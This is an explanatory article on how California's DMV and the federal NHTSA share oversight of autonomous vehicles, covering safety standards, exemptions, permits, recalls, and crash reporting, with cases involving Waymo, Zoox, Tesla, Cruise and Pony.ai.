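# How California's DMV and the federal NHTSA share authority over autonomous vehicles

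## What does each agency control?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States and oversees recalls. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may operate autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads, and where. A company that wants to carry paying passengers in California without a driver must meet both agencies' requirements.

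The two agencies' roles follow an older division between federal and state authority. Since the 1960s, the federal government has regulated how manufacturers build cars, while the states have licensed drivers, registered vehicles and written most traffic law. That division was easy enough to administer when the driver was always a person. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human monitoring the road. It falls under NHTSA's authority because it is vehicle equipment, and under the DMV's because it also does the driving.

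The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, and an automated driving system (ADS) is Level 3, 4 or 5. California's permit rules apply only to those levels. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the regulations the department adopted on 28 April 2026, excludes Level 2 driver assistance from its definition of an autonomous vehicle. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a human must keep watching the road. NHTSA can regulate cars at any level, including Level 2, because they are all motor vehicles.

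### Federal power over the vehicle

NHTSA's authority comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Vehicle Safety Act and now chapter 301 of title 49 of the US Code. Under section 30111, the agency issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are binding rules on how vehicles and equipment must perform. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. In practice, being objective means specifying a repeatable test, such as one that measures stopping distance from a given speed.

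Each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet all applicable standards and labels them as compliant. Selling a vehicle that does not comply is illegal. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, but afterwards it can test them, demand records and open investigations.

A vehicle can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the Act also covers defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect or a breach of an FMVSS must conduct a recall, which means notifying NHTSA and the owners and fixing the problem free of charge. NHTSA's regulations give the manufacturer five working days to file its report. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and, after hearing the manufacturer's side, order the recall. A software update can count as the remedy, so recalled vehicles may not need to go back to a garage.

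For an ADS, NHTSA's authority over defects matters more than its standards, because no FMVSS yet prescribes how well an ADS must drive. In a 2026 ruling on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, NHTSA pointed to this lack of performance requirements. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) interpreted this as the agency acknowledging that its authority over autonomous vehicles is limited. NHTSA still has authority over defects, however. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*, Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July 2026 after a vehicle drove into a fire scene. The vehicles' software could fail to detect heavy smoke.

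A national standard for autonomous vehicles is some way off. Reason reported in July 2026 that NHTSA would enter a three-year partnership with a consortium linked to SAE to gather data for such a standard.

Federal law (Section 30122) also forbids manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making inoperative any equipment that a manufacturer installed to meet a federal motor vehicle safety standard. A robotaxi company that buys ordinary certified cars and fits them with sensors and computers therefore has to leave the airbags, brakes and lights working as the standards require.

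Section 30113 lets NHTSA grant an exemption, which is permission to make or operate a vehicle that does not meet a particular FMVSS. The law offers several grounds, and the one that suits robotaxis is that compliance would stop a manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months. NHTSA also grants a narrower permission for research and demonstrations. It limited one such grant to a list of named vehicles and barred rides for revenue.

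### California's three permits

The DMV's authority comes from section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code, enacted in 2012. Except for testing, nobody may operate an autonomous vehicle on a public road in California until the DMV has approved the manufacturer's application. The section also directs the DMV to write the detailed regulations, and the 2026 rules are the latest version.

A company must first test with a driver in the seat, then test without one, and then apply to the DMV for a deployment permit, which allows it to operate commercially or for the public. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, meaning those with a gross weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. California did not allow autonomous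 vehicles that heavy on its roads until April.

A driverless car needs at least 100,000 test miles before deployment, and a driverless truck needs at least a million. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, 200,000 of the truck's miles must be driven in California. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles for the deployment application. The miles must be driven on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the automated driving system is meant to drive. A company therefore can't log all its test miles in quiet suburbs and then apply to serve downtown.

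Driving 50,000 miles doesn't prove much on its own. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles, so an ADS that drove as well as the average human would probably finish the distance without a crash, and so would one that drove somewhat worse. The mileage can reveal a system that fails often, but it provides very little evidence about rare and serious failures.

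That leaves a lot of weight on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to cover five areas:

- functional safety (what happens when a component fails)
- safety of the intended function (what happens when everything works as designed and the design still isn't good enough for the situation)
- artificial intelligence safety
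- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The DMV may have outside experts review the result. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving. A company therefore explains which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports the argument, without handing over all of that evidence.

NHTSA has no equivalent to the DMV's safety case requirement. For nearly a decade it has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but as Inside Global Tech notes, it neither approves nor comments on them, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions. During the DMV's rulemaking, some commenters objected that its safety case went further than the industry's definition of the term, but the DMV kept the requirement.

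Section 228.10 of the regulations requires the DMV to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that operating the ADS does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The regulations do not define unreasonable risk, which gives the department considerable discretion. The Vehicle Safety Act similarly defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury. In a sense, both agencies judge an ADS by the same standard, but the DMV does so before the vehicle carries the public, while NHTSA mostly does so after something has gone wrong.

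For a vehicle that needs no driver, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving an application. A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke it. The permit covers only what the company described in its application, so the company needs new approval to add a vehicle model, to operate in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each such application requires an updated safety case and, for an ordinary light vehicle, another 25,000 test miles. Since 1 July 2026, applicants for Level 4 and 5 light vehicles have also had to certify, among other things, that staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds.

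The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately authorises passenger service. The robotaxi company Waymo therefore needed the commission's approval in August 2026 for areas that the DMV had cleared the year before (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

### How a California application relies on federal law

The DMV does not run its own crash tests or measure braking distances. Under section 228.08 of the regulations, an applicant for a deployment permit has to supply the federal part of the picture itself:

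- It certifies that its vehicles comply with all applicable FMVSS and with California's equipment rules, or it produces evidence of an exemption from NHTSA. The regulations repeat the federal half of this specifically for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.
- It certifies that the ADS meets any FMVSS for the model year and makes no federally required equipment inoperative.
- It certifies that it has registered with NHTSA and knows its duties under federal safety law.

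It also hands over copies of the collision reports that it sent to NHTSA in the previous year.

When a company certifies that its vehicle meets every FMVSS, the DMV accepts the certification, although NHTSA has not approved it. It is quite possible that nobody outside the company has checked the vehicle against the federal standards by the time the DMV issues a permit. A vehicle with an exemption from those standards may have had more federal scrutiny before reaching the road, because NHTSA has already examined it, taken public comments and published its reasons for granting the exemption.

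### A robotaxi without a steering wheel

Waymo's cars started out as conventional vehicles, with steering wheels and pedals. Running such a car without a human driver does not by itself breach a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), so Waymo needs no exemption for it. Removing the controls can breach one, because NHTSA wrote many of its standards on the assumption that someone would be using them.

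| Vehicle | From NHTSA | From the DMV | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional car with an ADS, such as Waymo's | No advance permission; the manufacturer certifies compliance | Testing permits, then a deployment permit | Waymo runs a paid service |
| Zoox robotaxi | An exemption from parts of eight FMVSS | The same | NHTSA granted the exemption in July; Zoox applied for a deployment permit |
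| Tesla Cybercab | Nothing further if Tesla's certification stands; otherwise an exemption or a redesign | The same | NHTSA opened an audit of the certification in September |

Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no driving controls. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the first for American-built vehicles under the agency's programme. Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge fares. In March, NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on Zoox's application for that exemption, which involved standards including those for rear visibility, brakes, glazing and occupant crash protection.

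NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, it was the first of its type for a passenger-carrying vehicle with an ADS and no manual controls. It allows the legal maximum of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years; the fleet at the time was 105. The legal basis was NHTSA's finding that full compliance would keep a vehicle of at least equal overall safety off the market. The agency also attached a condition under which it will issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the ADS matures. This takes NHTSA somewhat beyond vehicle design and towards deciding how a company may operate, which seems similar to the DMV's role.

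The exemption did not let Zoox charge riders in California. In September, TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reported that the company was already charging riders in Las Vegas but needed approval from both the DMV and the CPUC before it could collect fares in San Francisco. It had applied for the DMV permit, which a Zoox vice president called "a couple-month process". On 25 November, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) still described a paid service in Las Vegas and an early rider programme in San Francisco, with rides in Santa Monica only for employees, their families and friends. In early December, the expanded San Francisco service was open only to early rider programme members, and Maxwell reported no date for a public opening.

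Zoox therefore charges fares in one state but not the other, with the same vehicle and the same federal exemption. The exemption lifts a federal ban on selling or operating a vehicle that does not meet certain standards. It does not authorize the use of California's roads, and NHTSA did not decide whether Zoox had met California's mileage and safety-case requirements. The DMV, in turn, cannot waive a federal motor vehicle safety standard, so a deployment permit could not have replaced a missing exemption.

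Tesla certified that its Cybercab meets all applicable FMVSS, without requesting an exemption before launch, although the vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Commercial service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to the vehicle.

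The dispute is over which safety standards are "applicable" to a car with no driver. A rule about what a driver must see in a mirror arguably has no purpose in such a car, and Axios wrote before the launch that the Zoox ruling should make Tesla more confident of avoiding the exemption process. But Zoox went through the full exemption process for a vehicle that lacks much the same equipment, and NHTSA granted the exemption, which would be odd if the standards had never applied. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that the agency considers the existing ones in force until it finishes. This suggests that Tesla has the harder argument, but the answer depends on the wording of each standard. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, and its investigation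 appears to be still open as of early December 2026.

To run a commercial Cybercab service in California, Tesla would have to give the DMV the same certification that NHTSA is now examining. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla will need either a redesigned vehicle or an exemption, which is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. If NHTSA accepts it, Tesla will still need the test miles, the safety case and the deployment permit, and its service in Texas doesn't satisfy any of these requirements.

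NHTSA's June 2026 brake-pedal proposal would remove one part of the problem for every manufacturer at once. According to Carscoops' *The Feds Could Soon Clear The Way For A Tesla*, vehicles that only an ADS can drive would no longer need a manual brake control. They would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars, but NHTSA would test this differently. Vehicles with pedals would stay under the current rules. The proposal then went to a 30-day comment period, and in September NHTSA still listed brake pedals among eight rulemakings in progress. It appears to remain a proposal, so it does not yet exempt vehicles without a pedal.

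A final rule would let a manufacturer certify a pedal-free braking system without an exemption and the cap on vehicle numbers that comes with it. The rule would not cover mirrors or wipers, which NHTSA is handling in other rulemakings. In California, it would change how a company fills in the federal part of its permit application, but the company would still need a permit from the DMV.

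## What happens when both agencies act on the same fault?

When an ADS makes a dangerous mistake, the company may have to recall the software under federal law and may also lose some of its permission to drive in California. Either process can go ahead without waiting for the other.

A federal recall requires the company to fix every affected vehicle or copy of the software, in every state, but it doesn't usually take the vehicles off the road in the meantime. A DMV order applies to one company's permit and limits what that company may do on California's roads. It can take effect the same day. The DMV doesn't prescribe a repair, but the company has to satisfy the department that it has dealt with the problem.

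Recalls also work differently for robotaxis than for private cars. A carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to accept a repair, while a robotaxi company usually owns its fleet and can update the software itself. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because vehicles that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every affected vehicle already had the new software when Waymo filed the report, so the recall publicly documented a repair that was already complete.

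### How a federal recall reaches the DMV

Two provisions in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* link the state's permits to federal recalls. Under section 228.14, a company that reports a safety defect in its ADS to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy of the report on the same day. Section 228.24(b)(5) allows the DMV to suspend a deployment permit immediately if the company's vehicles are subject to an open recall related to the ADS. The DMV can limit the suspension to the recalled vehicles, so a company with two generations of software on the road could keep the unaffected one running.

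The DMV can also act immediately if NHTSA determines that an ADS makes federally required safety equipment inoperative. For most other grounds, such as a failure to answer its questions, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit.

The DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit immediately, without a federal decision, if it determines that the vehicles pose an "imminent hazard". If it believes that such a hazard may exist, it can also shorten the time a company has to answer its questions.

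Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Section 228.22 added partial restrictions, so the DMV can now also reduce the size of a fleet, shorten its hours, require a person in each vehicle, or remove places, road types or weather conditions from the operational design domain.

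A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. A company under a restriction can also submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

### Waymo's freeway case

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The problems began in Phoenix in April 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's account to NHTSA that one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational fixes.

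On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo said the ADS could fail to recognise the construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks counts 13 incidents, which took place on only three days. Vehicles running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones, so these were probably not 13 independent failures. Each additional vehicle that makes the mistake still increases the risk that a road worker is hit.

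#### The June recall

The recall came after the pause. According to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter (2026), Waymo reported the recall on 12 June, and it covered 3,871 units, all using Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. The version of the report in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is dated 17 June, and Waymo filed another version on 2 July.

Quartz (2026) reported that the remedy was new software and extra operating protocols. The software was supposed to detect when a vehicle was in a closed construction zone and to avoid entering one. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* described the fix as still in development, with the vehicles staying off freeways until it was ready. A later recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), dates the start of the software update to 16 June. Waymo may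 have begun with a partial fix and finished it later.

Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways before the recall, and in June it called the restriction voluntary. The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, which could mean that it had issued its own order. That seems unlikely, at least for May, because the Assembly's paper, dated 8 June, counted only two DMV actions against autonomous vehicle companies up to then, and neither involved Waymo.

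Waymo went back to the freeways in late July, after saying it had updated the software and made other improvements. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July.

#### The November restriction

It lasted a little over three months. On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 appeared to try to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break to slow all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

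On 11 November, the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, barring driverless operation on every freeway in the state. Service on surface streets continued, and so did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The order became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the department had found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

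The DMV did not name a section of the regulations in its public statement, and two would fit. Section 228.22(c) allows an immediate restriction for an imminent hazard, and section 228.24(b)(9) allows an immediate suspension, revocation or restriction for the same reason. Section 228.22(c) applies to deployment permits but refers to a hazard from the company's "testing", perhaps because the drafters adapted it from the testing rules. Section 228.24(b)(9) refers to deployment, so it looks like the safer legal basis for restricting a commercial service.

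The open-recall provision, section 228.24(b)(5), was a third possibility, but the DMV relied on its own finding of a hazard. It is unclear whether the recall was still open by then. Waymo's return to the freeways in July suggests that the company considered the repair complete, but the November coverage does not include how many vehicles had received it. If all of them had, the provision probably would not have applied, even though vehicles were entering construction zones again, because it depends on whether the recall is open and not on whether the fix worked.

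The DMV's order is also broader than the recall, because it applies to Waymo's driverless freeway operation regardless of the software version or the type of mistake. The recall applied only to the fifth-generation ADS, while Waymo's newer Ojai vans use a sixth generation. The November coverage does not identify which generation was involved on Route 101. If the vehicles had the updated fifth-generation software, the remedy was inadequate, but if they had the sixth, the recall never applied to them. The traffic break on Interstate 280 involved a different kind of mistake, which a recall about construction zones would not have addressed.

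To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can recognise and safely handle work zones, emergency vehicles and anything else they may meet within their operational design domain. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the restriction will stay if the DMV still finds deficiencies after reviewing Waymo's measures.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides outside California too, although the DMV had no power to require this. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance and was working with the DMV "diligently and responsibly" to resume. As far as the coverage shows, it has not publicly disputed the order.

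The company also said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". It claims that, across all the miles its vehicles have driven without a human driver, they have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles.

Even if those figures are right, they don't address the DMV's concern. Waymo kept to surface streets for most of its history, so an average over all its miles mainly reflects that kind of driving. The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives through a work zone at freeway speed without hitting anybody. A company could have an excellent overall record and still have a serious problem in one setting. A partial restriction suits such a case because it keeps the cars off freeways but still allows them on surface streets,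 where the DMV has not alleged the same hazard.

NHTSA's known part in the case is the June recall, and coverage of the November incidents reports no new federal action. The agency could investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate and order Waymo to do more if it wasn't. The California restriction appears to still be in force as of early December. On 18 November, EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that the DMV had not announced a date for reconsidering the restriction and that Waymo had not set one for restarting freeway rides.

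### Cruise in 2023

In August 2023, days after the CPUC let General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, expand its paid service, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could not impose partial restrictions and did not want to shut the company down entirely, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. The 2026 restrictions mirror this arrangement, according to the Assembly's paper, but the DMV no longer needs the company's agreement.

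On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car stopped, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and the DMV gave it a list of steps towards reinstatement (Electrek, 2023).

The DMV gave four reasons. One, quoted by the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, was that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The 2026 rules replace that wording with the imminent hazard test. Another was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had shown officials a video of the crash that ended before the dragging.

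Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, about two weeks after the suspension. After a collision, the defective software in some cases made a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise had already stopped driverless operation nationwide, so the recall mainly determined what the company had to repair before restarting.

The federal penalty came in September 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its early reports to NHTSA, required by the Standing General Order on crashes, had left out the dragging. Both agencies acted on the software and on the company's incomplete account of the crash. Within weeks of the crash, the DMV took away Cruise's permission to operate, while NHTSA took almost a year to settle on a fine and further reporting duties.

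NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars braked too hard and caused rear-end crashes, and closed the investigation in August 2024 after Cruise recalled the software. By then, Cruise had been without driverless permits in California for ten months. It never regained them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

### Pony.ai in 2021 and 2022

The Pony.ai case was much smaller. In October 2021, one of the company's driverless test vehicles hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California. The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit the following month.

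NHTSA traced the crash to a diagnostic check in the software that could mistake a harmless rounding error for a sign that the vehicle had lost track of its location. The check shut down the ADS, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code soon afterwards. The March 2022 recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy.

The DMV did not restore Pony.ai's driverless permission when the recall was complete. In 2022 it also revoked the company's permit to test with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' records. According to the Assembly's paper, Pony.ai could test again by the end of that year, but only with a safety driver. The monitoring failure was unrelated to the rounding error, and a recall could not have fixed it because it wasn't a defect in the vehicle.

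### Was it worth acting twice?

The three cases show a fairly clear difference in what each agency can do:

| Task | NHTSA | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Stop driverless operation at once | Difficult; a contested recall order requires an investigation and a chance for the company to respond | Yes, on a finding of imminent hazard |
| Act outside California | Yes | No |
| Require a free repair | Yes, through a recall | No, but it can withhold permission until satisfied |
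| Limit roads, hours or fleet size | Mainly through conditions on an exemption or a settlement | Yes, since April 2026 |
| Respond to misleading reports | Civil penalties | Suspension or revocation |

The first six Waymo incidents happened in Arizona, where the DMV had no authority. The federal recall covered Arizona, but it didn't require Waymo to keep its cars off the freeways there. In both May and November, Waymo's pause outside California was voluntary. A company that didn't want to pause would probably have had time to keep driving in Phoenix while it argued with NHTSA.

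The agencies duplicated some work. Pony.ai had corrected its code and lost its driverless permit before it recalled three cars, so the recall probably prevented few crashes, if any. But the investigation produced a public explanation of the fault, which other developers could use to check their own software. The extra paperwork is also modest where the DMV accepts a copy of the federal report.

The argument for acting twice is stronger in Waymo's case. The company announced a fix, filed a recall and went back to the freeways, and then its vehicles entered another construction zone. The DMV's order responded to new incidents and required evidence that nobody appears to have required in July. For now, the order has removed the risk from Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways by keeping them off those roads. It is too early to say whether it has also made their freeway driving safer,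 because that can be judged only if the DMV lets them back.

The DMV could have acted sooner, because section 228.24(b) allowed it to restrict the recalled vehicles as soon as Waymo filed the recall in June. An order then would have changed little on the road, since Waymo had already stopped freeway rides, but it would have required the company to satisfy the DMV before restarting them in July. It is hard to know whether a review would have caught the problem, because that would have depended on how well Waymo's tests reproduced the closures its cars later encountered.

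## What must a company report after a crash, and to whom?

If an ADS is driving when a crash happens on a California road, the company behind it may have to report the crash to both agencies. NHTSA reads the reports for signs of a defect. The DMV uses them to judge whether a company should keep its permit. Since April 2026, the DMV has taken a copy of the federal report instead of requiring its own form, so the two collision reports are now almost identical. The bigger differences are in the other data California collects, especially mileage.

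### The federal order

NHTSA issued the first version of its Standing General Order (SGO) on 29 June 2021. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites section 30166(g) of title 49, which lets the agency order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. Manufacturers already had to tell NHTSA about defects they had identified. The order also required crash reports, so that the agency could look for defects a manufacturer had missed.

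The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. There were 108 of them in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi companies and software suppliers. Owners of cars with Level 2 systems do not have to report anything under the order.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change. Under that version, a company had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update on the tenth day, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). A second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023.

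NHTSA relaxed the order in its third amendment, issued on 24 April 2025. The amendment gave companies five days to report instead of one and dropped the requirement for updates at fixed intervals. Companies no longer had to file a monthly report when they had no crashes, and several companies no longer had to report the same crash unless they had different information. The amendment also added a damage threshold for minor ADS crashes.

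That version took effect on 16 June 2025 and appears to still be in force in December 2026. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form for now and said it was planning to make it a permanent regulation. Unless it does so, the reporting duty ends on 24 April 2028, three years after the amendment was issued.

#### Which crashes count

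A crash counts if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The 30-second window captures crashes in which the system handed control back to a person just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A crash can count even if the vehicle touched nothing, provided someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's crash.

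Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five calendar days to report a crash that involves any of the following:

- a death
- a person taken to hospital for treatment
- an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle that needs towing, but only if the reporting company's vehicle has an ADS

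The injury or tow can involve any person or vehicle in the crash. The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation in a news story or lawsuit counts as notice. The deadline stays the same even if it falls on a weekend.

Companies must report less serious crashes only for vehicles with an ADS, and the deadline is the 15th of the following month. A company must report such a crash if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000, if its vehicle was the only one involved, or if its vehicle struck another vehicle or object. This mainly excludes low-damage crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA concluded from thousands of earlier reports that such "fender bender" crashes were less likely to provide useful information.

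#### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports, with personal information removed, and updates them monthly. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold only three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, or the confidential parts of it. These are some of the most useful parts of a report. Without the version, for example, a reader can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a software fix.

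A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise settled over its incomplete reports for $1.5 million, far below that maximum.

### California's collision report

Before 2026, section 227.48 of the California regulations required a company to report a collision to the DMV within ten days, on form OL 316, if it caused any injury, death or property damage, however small. The rule was in the article on testing, and the article on deployment had no equivalent. It therefore appears not to have covered crashes on commercial trips under a deployment permit, which were the trips that carried paying members of the public.

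The 2026 rules closed that gap. Section 227.54 now covers crashes during testing (section 227.48 now deals with suspending permits), and section 228.34 covers crashes involving deployed vehicles. Both require the company to send the DMV the full federal report for each California crash, by the federal deadline, using an electronic template. Both have applied since the regulations took effect, which TÜV Rheinland's trade notice *USA* dates to 28 April 2026.

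The change shortened California's reporting deadline for serious crashes and lengthened it for minor ones. A company now has five days instead of ten to report a crash that sends someone to hospital, but it has until 15 December to report a scrape that happened on 1 November. The DMV also no longer receives reports of the least costly collisions in which another driver hit a test vehicle.

If NHTSA rescinds the order, companies must keep reporting to California under the order's June 2025 terms. The text doesn't mention expiry, so the DMV may need to clarify it before April 2028. For deployed vehicles, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* also accepts an equivalent report if NHTSA revises its requirements, but the testing article doesn't contain that wording.

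#### Mileage, stranded cars and hard braking

California also collects data that the federal order leaves out. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to report their test vehicles' autonomous mileage each month. They must also report immobilisations of driverless test vehicles, in which a vehicle stops in a travel lane and needs a person to intervene. Each entry includes how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.

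Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles. An event counts if the ADS slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This deceleration is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw a passenger forward. The event must also occur on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many city streets. The DMV chose the threshold to avoid collecting large numbers of reports about harmless or even sensible stops.

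These testing requirements began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect. Companies with deployment permits report mileage every quarter and, for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, immobilisations. Their first reports were due on 30 September 2026. They don't have to send regular reports of hard braking.

An application for a deployment permit must include the past year's federal collision reports, along with the company's test mileage and hard-braking events. Level 4 and 5 applicants must also report immobilisations, and Level 3 applicants must also report system failures.

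#### The end of disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report disengagements, the times when a vehicle left autonomous mode. The DMV abolished these reports because it no longer considered them the best measure of safety. They counted real failures together with cases where a test driver took over as a precaution or because the test was finished, so a cautious company could look worse than a reckless one.

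For vehicles with test drivers, the replacement is a monthly report of system failures that made the driver take over. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from January 2026, defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system (ADS) from reliably performing its part of the driving. For driverless tests, the replacement is the immobilisation report.

The DMV's criticism of disengagements is persuasive, but the new measure also has a weakness. A test driver might grab the wheel because the car is about to enter a closed lane. If every component was working as designed but the design was inadequate, the company could argue that there was no malfunction. The DMV could disagree, because the definition also covers "degraded" performance, but the company decides first what to report.

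| | NHTSA | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | ADS and Level 2 | ADS only |
| Serious crash | Five calendar days after notice | Same report, same deadline |
| Minor ADS crash | 15th of the following month, if it meets the damage rules | Same report, same deadline |
| No crashes | No report | Company must confirm there were none |
| Mileage | No | Monthly for testing, quarterly for deployment |
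| Immobilisations | No | Monthly for driverless testing, quarterly for Level 4 and 5 deployment |
| Hard braking | No | Monthly, for testing only |
| Dates | 16 June 2025 to 24 April 2028 | Collisions from 28 April 2026; testing data from 26 August; first quarterly reports due 30 September |

### One collision under both systems

Suppose a robotaxi with a deployment permit pulls away from a San Francisco kerb on Monday, 2 November 2026, and scrapes a parked car at five miles per hour. The ADS is driving, and nobody is hurt. The company learns of the crash immediately and expects the damage to cost $800.

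The crash caused $800 of damage, which is under $1,000, but the robotaxi struck another vehicle, so the company must report the crash to NHTSA and send the same report to the DMV by 15 December. If a human driver had scraped the robotaxi while it was standing still and caused the same damage, the company would not have had to report the crash to either agency.

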